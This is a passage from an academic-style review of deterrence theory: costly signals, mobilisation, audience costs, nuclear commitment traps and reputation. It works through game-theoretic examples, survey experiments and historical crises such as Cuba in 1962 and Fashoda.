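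Sunk costs are more promising when the threat protects an ally. An ordinary leader loses 20 if he abandons the ally, so he will spend at most 20 to prevent an attack on it. Suppose a second leader would be so ashamed of abandoning the ally that doing nothing would leave him at −130. He would retaliate instead, which would leave him at −120, so he would spend up to 120 to prevent the attack. A signal that cost 30 and was sure to work would easily separate the two, because only the second leader would send it.

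That may be why the closest example of a pure sunk-cost signal in nuclear history involves allies. During the Cold War the United States paid to install and maintain nuclear missiles in Western Europe, although Slantchev thinks they would have made no difference to the outcome of an all-out war. He suggests that Washington may have been paying mainly to show its commitment to Europe, but can't tell whether it was trying to convince the Soviets or reassure the Europeans.

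## Signals that also build strength, and signalling rules fixed in advance

Theorists often use mobilisation as their example of a sunk cost, although it also leaves a government with an army that is ready to fight. In Fearon's two games, the defender's chance of winning a war stays the same whatever signal he sends. Fearon recognised that arming or moving troops ought to improve that chance, and guessed that leaders still wouldn't bluff. In 2005 Slantchev built a model in which mobilising costs money and also improves the odds of winning, and some leaders in it do bluff.

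### An army as a commitment

Suppose a defender holds territory worth 0.6 to him and 0.5 to a challenger. War would cost the defender 0.2 and the challenger 0.01, on top of whatever they spend on troops. Each side's chance of winning is roughly its share of all the troops mobilised. The defender doesn't look willing to fight, because even with the best army he could choose for a war, his expected payoff would be −0.02, compared with 0 for giving the territory away.

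In Slantchev's model, the defender keeps the territory by spending 0.37 on troops at the start. If the challenger attacks, the challenger's best reply is to spend about 0.06 on troops, which leaves the defender with an 86 per cent chance of winning. Fighting then gives the defender 0.86 × 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.37, or about −0.05. Giving up gives him −0.37, because he has paid for an army and lost the territory. He would therefore fight, and the challenger does not attack because he would gain nothing from the war.

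Mobilising gives him a reason to fight because the army is useful to him only if he fights. The expense alone doesn't, since it is a sunk cost. Unlike the penalty *k*, which made backing down worse for him, mobilising makes fighting more attractive.

Fearon and Jervis both doubted that mobilisation was much of a signal. Fearon argued that leaders in a crisis rarely worry mainly about the expense, so it does little to distinguish the resolved from the unresolved. Slantchev replies that states mobilise mainly to improve their chances in a war, and a state with better chances has more reason to fight. This is convincing for conventional forces, such as an army that might have to fight its way to West Berlin. It is less convincing for nuclear weapons under mutual assured destruction, where another hundred warheads would not improve either side's chances of winning in any meaningful sense.

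### Bluffs that nobody calls, and wars that nobody misjudges

In the full model, the defender doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory, and any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The defender mobilises, and the challenger either drops his claim or mobilises too. The defender then gives up or resists, and if he resists, the challenger has to attack or back down. Slantchev works through two cases that differ only in how much a war would harm the challenger.

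| | War costs the challenger 0.35 | War costs the challenger 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender spends on troops | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Challenger drops his claim | 33% | 36% |
| Challenger mobilises, defender gives up | 67% | 45% |
| War | 0% | 19% |
| Defender's average payoff | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When war is expensive for the challenger, the defender spends less on troops, which lets some challengers bluff. Every challenger who values the territory at more than 0.33 spends 0.33 on troops, including some who value it at less than 0.42 and would back down if resisted. These bluffers make up 13 per cent of the challengers who mobilise. Resisting a bluffer would bring the defender 0.6, but resisting anyone else would bring him about −0.09, because the challenger now has more than four-fifths of the troops. On average, resisting would bring him roughly zero, so he may as well give up. He could prevent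 the bluffing by spending 0.28 at the start, but that would cost him more than it saved.

In Fearon's model, a resolved leader can always accept a larger penalty for backing down than a bluffer would risk, because he never expects to incur it. A leader who signals with troops has to pay for all of them, so he stops at a level that some bluffers can match. Slantchev suspects that these bluffs go uncalled only because his model gives private information to the challenger alone. If the defender had some too, a bluffer might occasionally face a defender who was ready to fight.

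When the challenger loses little by fighting, bluffing disappears and war becomes possible. A challenger who values the territory at 0.5 would have to spend about 0.5 on troops to make the defender give up, leaving him with nothing. If he spends about 0.1 and fights, he gains 0.03 on average. The defender can work out from the size of this army exactly how much the challenger wants the territory, and knows that resisting means war. But the defender has already spent 0.25, enough that he prefers fighting to giving up. If he had known the challenger's value from the start, he would have spent 0.37, and the challenger would not have challenged him.

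Challengers who value the territory at more than 0.55 build the larger army and get what they want without a war. The danger comes from moderately determined challengers. This contradicts a general result that Jeffrey Banks proved in 1990, that when the balance of power is fixed, a state that expects more from war also runs a higher risk of it. As Slantchev acknowledges, the wars in his model depend on its rule that the two sides can't negotiate once they have seen each other's armies. Real governments could still negotiate at that point, although the railway timetables of 1914 suggest that they may not have long to do so.

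In this model, the defender can also spend more on troops when peace holds than when war breaks out. If fighting costs the challenger 0.25, the defender spends 0.5, twice as much as in the case with war, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of having to give up the territory.

A state may also mobilise because it expects deterrence to fail. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University with case studies of Berlin and Kosovo, argues that mobilising can then be better than tying hands, because it leaves the state stronger in the war that follows. The advantage grows if the state is pessimistic about deterrence or dislikes risk. This would explain why governments keep using a signal that Fearon's model ranks as inferior.

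### Costs paid later and costs recovered

Quek relaxes Fearon's division differently. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* he asks when the signaller incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on his carrying out the threat. Each question has two possible answers, which gives four kinds of signal, and Fearon's games cover only two of them.

| | Cost is the same whatever he does | Cost depends on whether he carries out the threat |
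|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Paid later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

An instalment cost is a fixed cost that the signaller will have to pay in the future, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. Quek estimates that upkeep at about $260 million a year for a base with twenty warheads. He divides the projected cost of the whole American arsenal equally among its warheads, which probably overstates the cost of a base because the total includes submarines and long-range missiles. A challenger may doubt that the payments will continue, so a state that signals in instalments may also have to tie its hands.

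A signaller incurs a reducible cost now but can offset it by carrying out his threat. If he buys weapons today, he won't have to buy them during the war. Bomb shelters and evacuations make a war less painful, even if they don't help win it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy announced that the families of American personnel were leaving the base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and this report reached Khrushchev just before he proposed a settlement. It arrived with news of a higher American nuclear alert and a journalist's leak that an invasion was close, so nobody can tell how much the hospital report mattered.

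The example from Fearon's game shows why a resolved defender would like this kind of signal. Half of defenders there are resolved, and one who separates himself from the unresolved deters 40 per cent of challengers. Suppose he spends 0.32 on shelters that would reduce his losses in a war by exactly 0.32. An unresolved defender gains nothing by copying him, because someone who would give in if attacked has no use for shelters. The resolved defender recovers the 0.32 if he has to fight, so he loses it only when the challenger is deterred. His average payoff is 1.38 − 0.4 × 0.32 = 1.25, compared with 1.06 for a sunk cost and 1.38 for tied hands.

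Altman and Quek argue that pure sunk costs are so rare because a state with money to spend on showing resolve can usually use it to improve its odds in a war or to prepay part of the war's cost. Spending it on a signal that does neither would be foolish.

Quek's experiments on sunk costs and tied hands also covered his two new signals. He recruited 1,707 American adults through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk in December 2017, and each judged one kind of signal at one level of cost. The table gives their average ratings of how likely the threat was to be carried out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

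| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at the low level. For instalments, chance alone would produce a difference in believability as large as the one between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 about 15 per cent of the time. Quek suggests that people discount future costs and find it especially plausible that someone would act to get his money back.

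A signal that costs nothing is the same in all four experiments, yet its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because of the wording. Reducible costs started from the lowest rating and so had the most room to rise. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows. Cheap talk also did better than theory predicts, since 54 per cent of people who read about a sunk cost of 0 still found the threat credible.

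### Letting a rule choose the signal

In all these models the defender knows how resolved he is when he picks his signal. Sawada and colleagues consider a defender who must decide earlier. He publicly adopts a rule that assigns a costly act to each level of resolve, then learns how much he values the prize and does what the rule requires. The challenger sees the act and decides whether to attack. If attacked, the defender is free to fight or give in.

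The rule greatly reduces the sunk cost a signal needs. Normally that cost has to be high enough to discourage bluffing, which meant 0.32 in the worked example. A defender bound by a rule can't bluff, so what it does when resolved only needs to look different from what it does when unresolved. If the smallest visible act has a sunk cost of 0.1, the defender can take that act when resolved and do nothing when unresolved.

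The defender can do better still if he is likely to be resolved. Suppose the chance is 80 per cent and the other figures stay the same. If the resolved defender bears the cost, the average is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the unresolved defender bears it instead, the average is only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the challenger learns just as much. Under the best rule, therefore, a resolved defender does nothing and an unresolved one bears a cost of 0.1. A challenger who sees no costly act knows that the defender is resolved, because an unresolved one would have had to act. Costly effort is also a sign of weak resolve in Reich's crisis model, although that model has no rule fixed in advance.

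When everyone's type is revealed, a resolved defender averages 1.38 and an unresolved one 0, before subtracting any losses from signalling. The overall average is 0.8 × 1.38 = 1.10, minus the average loss from signalling.

| How the defender signals | Average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No signal available | 0.81 | 60% |
| Back-down cost of up to 0.2 | 0.78 | 60% |
| Sunk cost of 0.32, no rule | 0.85 | 48% |
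| Rule: the resolved defender pays 0.1 | 1.02 | 48% |
| Rule: the unresolved defender pays 0.1 | 1.08 | 48% |
| Back-down cost of 0.53 or more | 1.10 | 48% |

Ordinary sunk costs are barely better than no signal, because four in five defenders bear the 0.32 cost. The rule avoids nearly all of that cost. It does not quite match a large penalty for backing down, which costs nothing when it separates resolved defenders from unresolved ones, but it does much better than a small penalty. If the chance of being resolved were below a half, the usual arrangement, in which the resolved defender bears the cost, would have a lower expected cost.

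### Could a law or an alert plan bind a government?

The unresolved defender has a strong incentive to break the rule. If he obeys it, he loses 0.1 by announcing that he won't fight, every challenger attacks, and he ends up at −0.1. If he does nothing, challengers take him for a resolved defender, and he averages 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. He gains 0.42 by cheating, compared with 0.22 under the rule that requires the costly signal from the resolved defender. Cheating is also easier to hide under this rule because he only has to do nothing.

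Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment to later research, but their example gives a rough idea of how much it matters. If half of unresolved defenders evade the rule and challengers know this, doing nothing becomes weaker evidence of resolve, and the average payoff falls from 1.08 to about 0.91. That is still higher than the 0.85 from ordinary sunk costs, so the rule can be worth having even if some defenders evade it.

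They suggest that laws could provide the commitment, and point to plans that already link circumstances to costly acts. The American DEFCON system ties military readiness to the level of threat, and a federal regulation on "graduated mobilization response" treats preplanned steps towards mobilisation as part of deterrence. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy's advisers that the Russians would know immediately if American forces reduced their alert. He also wanted the bombers to stand down as soon as possible, because the alert was using up spare parts.

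McNamara's remarks show that alerts are visible and expensive, but also that a government decided for itself when to change one. In the model, a rule fixed in advance determines when the signal changes. Alert plans also depend mainly on how dangerous the situation looks, whereas the rule has to depend on how much the government cares about the prize. No court or general can check how much a president cares about Estonia. A law could use a stand-in, such as a vote in the legislature, but a government with influence over the vote could manipulate the signal.

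Sawada and colleagues also propose algorithms that would assess the state's resolve and issue warnings or use up ammunition harmlessly. The government would still decide whether to fight, unlike with automatic nuclear launch. But somebody has to supply the algorithm with information about the government's resolve, and the challenger has to believe that nobody tampered with it. The idea seems sound in theory, but the existing plans are poor evidence that a state could adopt it.

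### Do costlier military signals coerce better?

Researchers have mostly tested military signals in cases of compellence, where it is easier to see whether the target complied. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that the United States has weakened its own threats by relying on volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones and borrowed money, which make force less of a burden to use. By her count, 55 per cent of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards.

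*Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, by Sechser, points out that those percentages come from only 19 cases. He disputes three of the Cold War successes, and without them the rate falls to 27 per cent. One of the three is a secret nuclear threat that Dulles supposedly made to China in 1953 to end the Korean War. Dulles spoke to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who denied passing the message on, and China made no concessions beyond those it had already agreed to. Sechser accepts that the three cases are ambiguous, but in a sample this small, a few judgements can produce or remove the whole pattern.

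He also finds the argument odd, since an enemy has little reason to doubt that a state will use force when doing so costs it little. The worked example supports him. If war cost the defender 0.3 instead of 1.5, even the unresolved defender would get 0.48 − 0.3 = 0.18 from fighting and would fight without any signal. A threat is therefore more believable when it costs less to carry out, even though a signal must be costly for a bluffer to send. Sechser thinks using force still costs the United States too much to make its threats credible. Threats against Libya failed in 2011 because the United States was unwilling to send ground troops, and President Obama had said so publicly.

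Comparisons between land, naval and air forces give mixed results. In her master's thesis at the University of Virginia, *Strength in Signals* (2014), Abigail Post found that all three worked equally well. Higher sunk costs made no difference, but targets complied more often if the signal tied the sender's hands at all. In *Flying to Fail* (2019), she examined 210 cases of compellence and found that threats were less likely to succeed with air signals than with the alternatives.

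The later result seems to support costly signalling, because aircraft are the cheaper signal, but it could have other explanations. Post argues that aircraft also create less political pressure to follow through, carry less risk of a clash and do less to change the balance of power. Any of these could explain why they fail. A government may also send aircraft because it doesn't care enough to send an army, in which case its weak resolve would explain both the choice of signal and the failure.

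More recently, Post and Sechser try to separate these explanations in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, using new data on threats in international crises. They find that mobilising makes compellence more effective, and conclude that it probably works by shifting the local balance of forces rather than by putting the leader's reputation at stake. This fits Slantchev's view that mobilising does more than send a costly signal. If so, a target may give way because it now expects to lose, whatever it believes about the other side's resolve.

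## Public threats, audience costs and reputation

In Fearon's 1997 games, leaders lose least when they signal through a penalty for backing down, but the games assume that penalty without explaining it. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon had already suggested that it might come from the people who see a leader make a threat and can punish him. An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers from voters, elites or foreign observers for making a threat and not carrying it out. If a president threatens war and then does nothing, voters may think him incompetent, and other governments may stop believing him. Fearon argued that democracies should be able to signal intentions more credibly than autocracies, because their leaders answer to a stronger audience.

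### How a crisis ties a leader's hands

Fearon modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at every moment. The crisis lasts until one of them attacks or backs down. A leader who backs down loses the prize and also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. He might be able to drop the matter on the first day without much notice, but not after a month of speeches and troop movements. Fearon kept this cost separate from the loss of the prize, which stays the same throughout the crisis.

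*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) models crisis bargaining as a game that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy both want a prize worth 2, and war would give each a payoff of −6. The audience cost rises by 3 a week in the democracy and by 1 a week in the autocracy.

| Weeks of public confrontation | Democracy's payoff if it backs down | Autocracy's payoff if it backs down | Either side's payoff from war |
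|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | −6 |
| 2 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| 4 | −12 | −4 | −6 |
| 6 | −18 | −6 | −6 |

After two weeks the democracy would rather fight than retreat. The autocracy could still back down with a payoff of −2, so it would do so at that point. Foreseeing this, it backs down at the start and avoids that loss. The democracy gets the prize even though it values it no more than the autocracy does and would suffer just as much in a war.

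In Fearon's own version, neither leader knows how much the other fears war. The leaders who fear it most drop out early, so the longer a crisis lasts, the more likely it is that those who remain would fight. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger audience is always less likely to back down. He also concluded that military strength and the importance of the issue have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both governments had already considered what they knew about these factors.

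Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, point out that if audience cost theory is right, a democracy could bully other states by making belligerent threats that would be too damaging to retract. Two accountable governments could also commit themselves before either has learnt how far the other will go, and then fight over something neither thought worth a war.

### When a strict audience is a handicap

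Özyurt keeps the rules of Fearon's game but adds some stubborn leaders, who will never back down. A leader might be stubborn because he is convinced that his parliament would never ratify a concession. The rest are flexible and would back down if it were in their interest. Each side knows how common stubborn leaders are, but not whether its opponent is one.

This can reverse Fearon's result. With the payoffs in the table, the democracy has the advantage only if fewer than one leader in four is stubborn. In general, the limit is the value of the prize divided by the sum of that value and the cost of war, which here is 2/(2 + 6).

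If one leader in ten is stubborn, the autocracy gives up immediately 60 per cent of the time, and a flexible democracy gets an average payoff of 1.2 while a flexible autocracy gets 0. If four leaders in ten are stubborn, the democracy is the one that gives up immediately, 40 per cent of the time, and a flexible autocracy gets an average payoff of 0.8 while a flexible democracy gets 0.

This is because the democracy, with its strict audience, loses 3 for each week it waits, so it keeps bluffing only if it thinks the autocracy is quite likely to give in soon. In equilibrium, flexible autocracies give in quickly, and when four in ten leaders are stubborn, an autocracy that has held out for a week must be one of them. The autocracy loses only 1 a week, so flexible democracies give in more slowly, and holding out for a week is weaker evidence that a democracy is stubborn.

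Özyurt finds that a high initial penalty for backing down always helps a leader who makes a public threat, but a penalty that grows quickly may not. He suggests that mobilising troops might raise the initial penalty and that a free press might make it grow faster. He also thinks his result could explain why democratic leaders make firm public threats only sometimes. George H. W. Bush explicitly threatened Iraq in 1990, but both he and Clinton were vague about Bosnia. Britain was mild with Iran in the 1951 Abadan crisis but stern with Argentina in 1982. These cases fit the model, but they differ in too many other ways to be strong evidence for it.

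### Asking the voters

Audience costs are hard to observe. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco 2018) describes the usual explanation, that leaders who face large costs will foresee them and never back down, so nobody sees the punishment. Some researchers therefore call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. Even when a leader does back down, the cost may have been large, because a country might accept a large cost if it expected the peace that followed to last (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco 2018).

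In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz tested audience costs using hypothetical retreats. He told more than a thousand American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion went ahead in both stories, but 49 per cent disapproved of the president who had made the empty threat, compared with 33 per cent for the one who had stayed out. Asked why, people mentioned his inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence, much as the theory predicts.

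Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that this comparison mixes two kinds of disapproval. According to PoliSciData's summary, *Two Types of Audience Costs*, they argued that audiences penalise leaders both for being inconsistent and for threatening force in the first place. They called the second penalty a belligerence cost. Their experiment separated the two and suggested that earlier experiments had overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

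Suppose that six of Tomz's sixteen points came from people who disliked the threat itself. Those six points are a sunk cost, since the president loses them whether or not the threat is carried out. Only the other ten make the threat more credible, because they give the president a reason to carry it out.

Even those ten points may not be enough to stop a president from backing down. Tomz compared a president who backs down with one who never made a threat, but a president who has already made one has to choose between backing down and war. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) argue that nobody can judge a democratic leader's threats without comparing these two outcomes, so they ran two large survey experiments that measured a president's approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. If 50 per cent of voters would approve of him after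 an empty threat and 45 per cent after a war, he still has a political reason to back down, even if he would have been much more popular had he made no threat.

A president can also reduce audience costs by explaining why he backed down. Snyder and Borghard cite survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which these costs were much smaller when the president said that new information had made it wise to back down. They also suspect that surveys exaggerate audience costs, because a survey draws respondents' attention to the broken threat and the evening news may not.

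Voters can punish a leader only for what they find out about. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, models citizens who would punish a bad policy if they knew as much as their leader, but who have to learn about it from politicians with their own motives or from media that may be inaccurate or biased. Elections alone are therefore a poor guide to the strength of an audience. Some autocrats also have audiences, because a ruling party that can remove its leader can punish him for an empty threat. This makes his threats more credible as long as foreigners can see that he might be punished. In data on militarised disputes, democracies are no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies.

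### Looking for audience costs in history

Snyder and Borghard searched the crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an autocracy, and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. They couldn't find a clear case of a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through, which would have been the best evidence for audience costs.

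They think this is partly because leaders rarely make the kind of threat the theory depends on. When Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises in the 1970s, they found no threats that committed a government to anything it was not already committed to. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" and left the time, place and method open. If they later wanted to retreat, they could say the other side's action was not the sort they had meant, or that they had carried out the threat in some milder way, such as an Olympic boycott.

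The public also seems to care more about the policy than about whether the leader keeps his word. The Reagan administration threatened Nicaragua over a delivery of Soviet fighter aircraft, then dropped the matter when it turned out that no aircraft were coming. A public that cared mainly about consistency should have been annoyed, but relief seems more likely. Snyder and Borghard cite the Suez crisis of 1956 as a case where a democracy issued a clear ultimatum, backed down and escaped punishment at home. The American public did punish its government over the Iran hostage crisis. But Snyder and Borghard found audience costs only as a secondary influence, in a few cases where the public had wanted a hard line before anybody made a threat.

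Fashoda, a favourite example of the theory's supporters, has the same problem. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over a fort on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising letters to the French, which seemed to tie his hands. But the public and much of his cabinet were already furious with France, and Salisbury was more flexible than they were. They would probably have punished him for giving way even if he had not published the letters.

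The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying about a dozen great-power crises in which a democracy prevailed over a non-democracy. He found little sign that audience costs explained the outcomes. The same year, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the statistical studies that had seemed to support Fearon. They showed that the standard databases consist largely of disputes in which no leader made a relevant threat. Among threats that actually demanded something, those made by democracies were not significantly more successful than those made by other states.

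None of this shows that voters would forgive an empty threat, since leaders who expect punishment may avoid making one. But if leaders usually avoid clear commitments, audience costs can't usually be the reason their threats work. Fearon's claim that audience costs are crucial to how crises unfold looks much weaker than his claim that they exist.

### The commitment trap

Nuclear threats are a good test of audience costs, because a penalty for backing down large enough to make a president carry one out would be both useful and frightening. Sagan (2000), in *The Commitment Trap*, examined the American policy of "calculated ambiguity", under which officials hinted that the United States might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons but never said that it would. Sagan argued that the policy could not achieve both of its aims, deterring an attack and leaving the president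 free to decide how to respond.

He listed five things an adversary would consider when judging whether the United States would use nuclear weapons: the interests at stake, the likely counter-attack, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of nuclear retaliation, and the damage to the president's reputation from failing to carry out a threat. An adversary can estimate the first four in advance, and a speech will not change them. A threat therefore adds to deterrence only by increasing the damage the president would suffer from not carrying it out, which also makes the president more likely to use nuclear weapons if deterrence fails.

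An example with invented figures shows why this worried him. Suppose that without a nuclear threat, the chance of a chemical attack is 10 per cent, and the chance that the president would respond to one with nuclear weapons is 5 per cent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.5 per cent. If a threat cuts the chance of attack to 4 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 50 per cent, the overall chance of nuclear use quadruples to 2 per cent.

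Supporters of the policy usually pointed to the Gulf War of 1991. President Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that "you and your country will pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq didn't use them. Senior Iraqis later said this was because they feared nuclear retaliation. But Bush gave the same warning in the letter against terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, and Iraq still ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields. The Americans had also threatened to overthrow the regime if it used chemical or biological weapons, which may have frightened Saddam more. Sagan reasonably concludes that nobody knows what effect the implied nuclear threat had.

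The threat was a bluff, because Bush had decided the month before not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. He and his advisers said so in their memoirs. Sagan feared that these revelations would push later presidents to make more explicit threats, since adversaries would now take a vague one for another bluff. Officials were already finding it hard to stay vague. In 1998 the general in charge of American strategic forces told reporters that, under American policy, nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction.

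Sagan's best evidence that a vague threat can trap a president comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles turned up in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He thought his warning had made doing nothing more dangerous. This is strong evidence that a leader can feel bound by his own words. But the warning didn't commit him to a particular response, and he chose a naval blockade over an air strike. He and General Maxwell Taylor also worried about American credibility in Berlin, so their intended audience was at least partly foreign.

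Researchers have since tested Sagan's argument on 1,001 American adults. The respondents read about a fictional President Smith who learns that North Korea is planning a chemical attack. In one version he only announces the intelligence. In another he promises an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table, and in a third he threatens to use the nuclear arsenal. In every version, North Korea then attacks the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith responds with either nuclear or conventional weapons. The respondents then rated how he handled the crisis.

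When Smith used only conventional weapons, people who had read his vague threat approved of him about as much as people who had read no threat. The explicit nuclear threat created an audience cost, since approval was clearly lower when he failed to carry it out. But after a vague threat, people disapproved of Smith more if he used nuclear weapons than if he didn't. Neither kind of threat made people more likely to want nuclear weapons used.

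In a follow-up experiment, people who read the vague threat thought nuclear use was about as likely as people who read the explicit one did. Those who read the vague threat apparently understood what Smith might do but didn't feel that he had promised to do it.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that American voters would not punish a president for backing away from a vague nuclear threat, as long as he retaliated in some other way. It did not test a president who did nothing, and it can't show how allies or enemies would react. A president might also feel bound by a threat even if voters would let him abandon it. Kennedy had no such poll to consult when he wished he had kept quiet. If presidents really can abandon vague threats without being punished, Sagan's own logic implies that those threats add little to deterrence.

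### What an adversary learns from politics

Audience costs make a threat more credible only if the adversary takes them into account. Snyder and Borghard doubt that many do. An autocrat would have to study opinion in the other country, conclude that voters would punish a retreat, and believe that their leader feared this. Psychologists have found that people tend to see the other side as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character rather than the pressures on it.

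*Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Sukin and Seitz, 2026) reports a survey experiment suggesting that public opinion affects how people interpret a state's nuclear signals, particularly when the state is a democracy. The leader's psychology and ideology also affect how people interpret these signals. Sukin and Seitz conclude that others may discount a large arsenal if the public does not support the policy behind it.

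Here a supportive public makes a threat believable because it is evidence that the leader never wanted to abandon the threat, not because, as in Fearon's theory, the public would punish him for doing so. This mechanism is closer to the view of Kenneth Schultz, who argued that a democracy's threats are most convincing when the opposition party backs them. It would explain why broad support for a threat seems to help even though audience costs are so hard to find. Still, the people Sukin and Seitz surveyed were not foreign leaders deciding whether to defy a nuclear threat.

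### Why one retreat might weaken later threats

A leader who fails to carry out a threat may lose credibility with foreign governments. Economists study this kind of reputation with the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain has shops in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to deter the rest.

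Backward induction implies that the chain shouldn't fight. In the twentieth and last town, it has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town can't affect what happens in the twentieth, and the chain shares the market in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning runs back to the first town. Selten accepted the logic but admitted that he would fight anyway, and called the result a paradox.

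In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little private information removes the paradox. Their argument also applies to a defender who faces a series of challengers. In a simple example, each challenger gets 1 if it attacks and the defender concedes, −1 if it attacks and the defender fights, and 0 if it does not attack, so it attacks when the chance of a fight is below one half. Three in ten defenders are tough and always fight. The rest get 2 when nobody challenges them, 0 for conceding and −1 for fighting.

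With only one dispute, the chance of a fight is 30 per cent and the challenger attacks. Now suppose each of a hundred defenders faces two disputes.

- If someone challenges them in the first dispute, the thirty tough ones fight, and so do thirty of the seventy ordinary ones.
- Half of those who fought are tough, so the second challenger can do no better by attacking than by staying at home. Suppose he stays at home half the time.
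- An ordinary defender who fights the first challenger loses 1 and has an even chance of gaining 2 later. That makes fighting as good for him as conceding, so he is willing to do it.
- The first challenger can work all this out. Sixty defenders in a hundred would fight him, so he stays at home.

Half of defenders must be tough to deter a single challenger. Each further dispute halves the share needed to deter the first challenger, to a quarter with two disputes, an eighth with three and about one in a thousand with ten. A share of 30 per cent is therefore enough to deter the first of two challengers but not a single challenger.

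In the game, a tough defender never concedes, so a defender who concedes once reveals that he is ordinary, and every later challenger attacks him. This is the usual argument for fighting over places that don't seem worth it. It was why Taylor thought a weak response in Cuba would damage American credibility in Berlin.

Reputation is a poor argument for nuclear retaliation, though. A leader whose country has already been destroyed has no later disputes in which a reputation could help him, like the chain in the twentieth town. When the victim is an ally, he may have other allies to think of, but in the earlier example retaliating left him 100 points worse off than conceding, and each lost ally lowered his payoff by 20. To come out ahead, he would have to prevent more than five later attacks with his own cities in ruins. A reputation for resolve is worth more to a state that can earn it in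 small disputes.

### Do rivals remember?

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer disputed the chain-store game's assumption that every challenger remembers what the defender did and draws the right conclusion. He studied crises before the First World War and concluded that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they like to its circumstances. They therefore see an adversary who stands firm as resolute, but think one who backs down had no choice and expect him to stand firm next time. If Mercer is right, a state can hardly get a reputation for weakness among its enemies, so it has little reason to fight merely to avoid one.

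In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined what leaders discussed during crises. He found that they judged a threat by the other side's present power and interests, and hardly mentioned its past behaviour. Khrushchev set deadlines for the Western powers to leave Berlin and did nothing when the deadlines passed. American and British leaders still took Soviet threats more seriously as the Soviet arsenal grew, whereas the chain-store view predicts that Khrushchev's inaction would have ruined his credibility.

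These findings are limited because both scholars studied crises. Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) explains the problem. A challenger who starts a dispute with a defender who obviously cares about the issue must be unusually determined, so threats made during a crisis tend to fail just where they are most credible. Something similar should apply to reputation. If a reputation for firmness works, it deters challengers, and there is no crisis to study. Once leaders are debating how to handle a crisis, the reputation has already failed to deter, so it is natural for them to talk about troops and interests.

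Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo therefore asked in 2015 whether a state's record affects how often others challenge it in the first place. Using data on militarised disputes, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges, as the chain-store game predicts. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that past actions don't matter at all, although weak or divided states might both back down and attract challengers for reasons the data don't capture.

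The two sides may be describing different decisions. A government may look at other states' records when choosing whom to challenge, then at the balance of forces once the confrontation begins. For nuclear threats, the present situation probably matters more than the record, since no state has carried one out against a nuclear-armed enemy. But states can build a record of making threats without acting on them. Sukin and Seitz describe Putin as the boy who cried wolf, and think Russia and North Korea have worn out their nuclear credibility by repeating their threats.

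### What private threats can do

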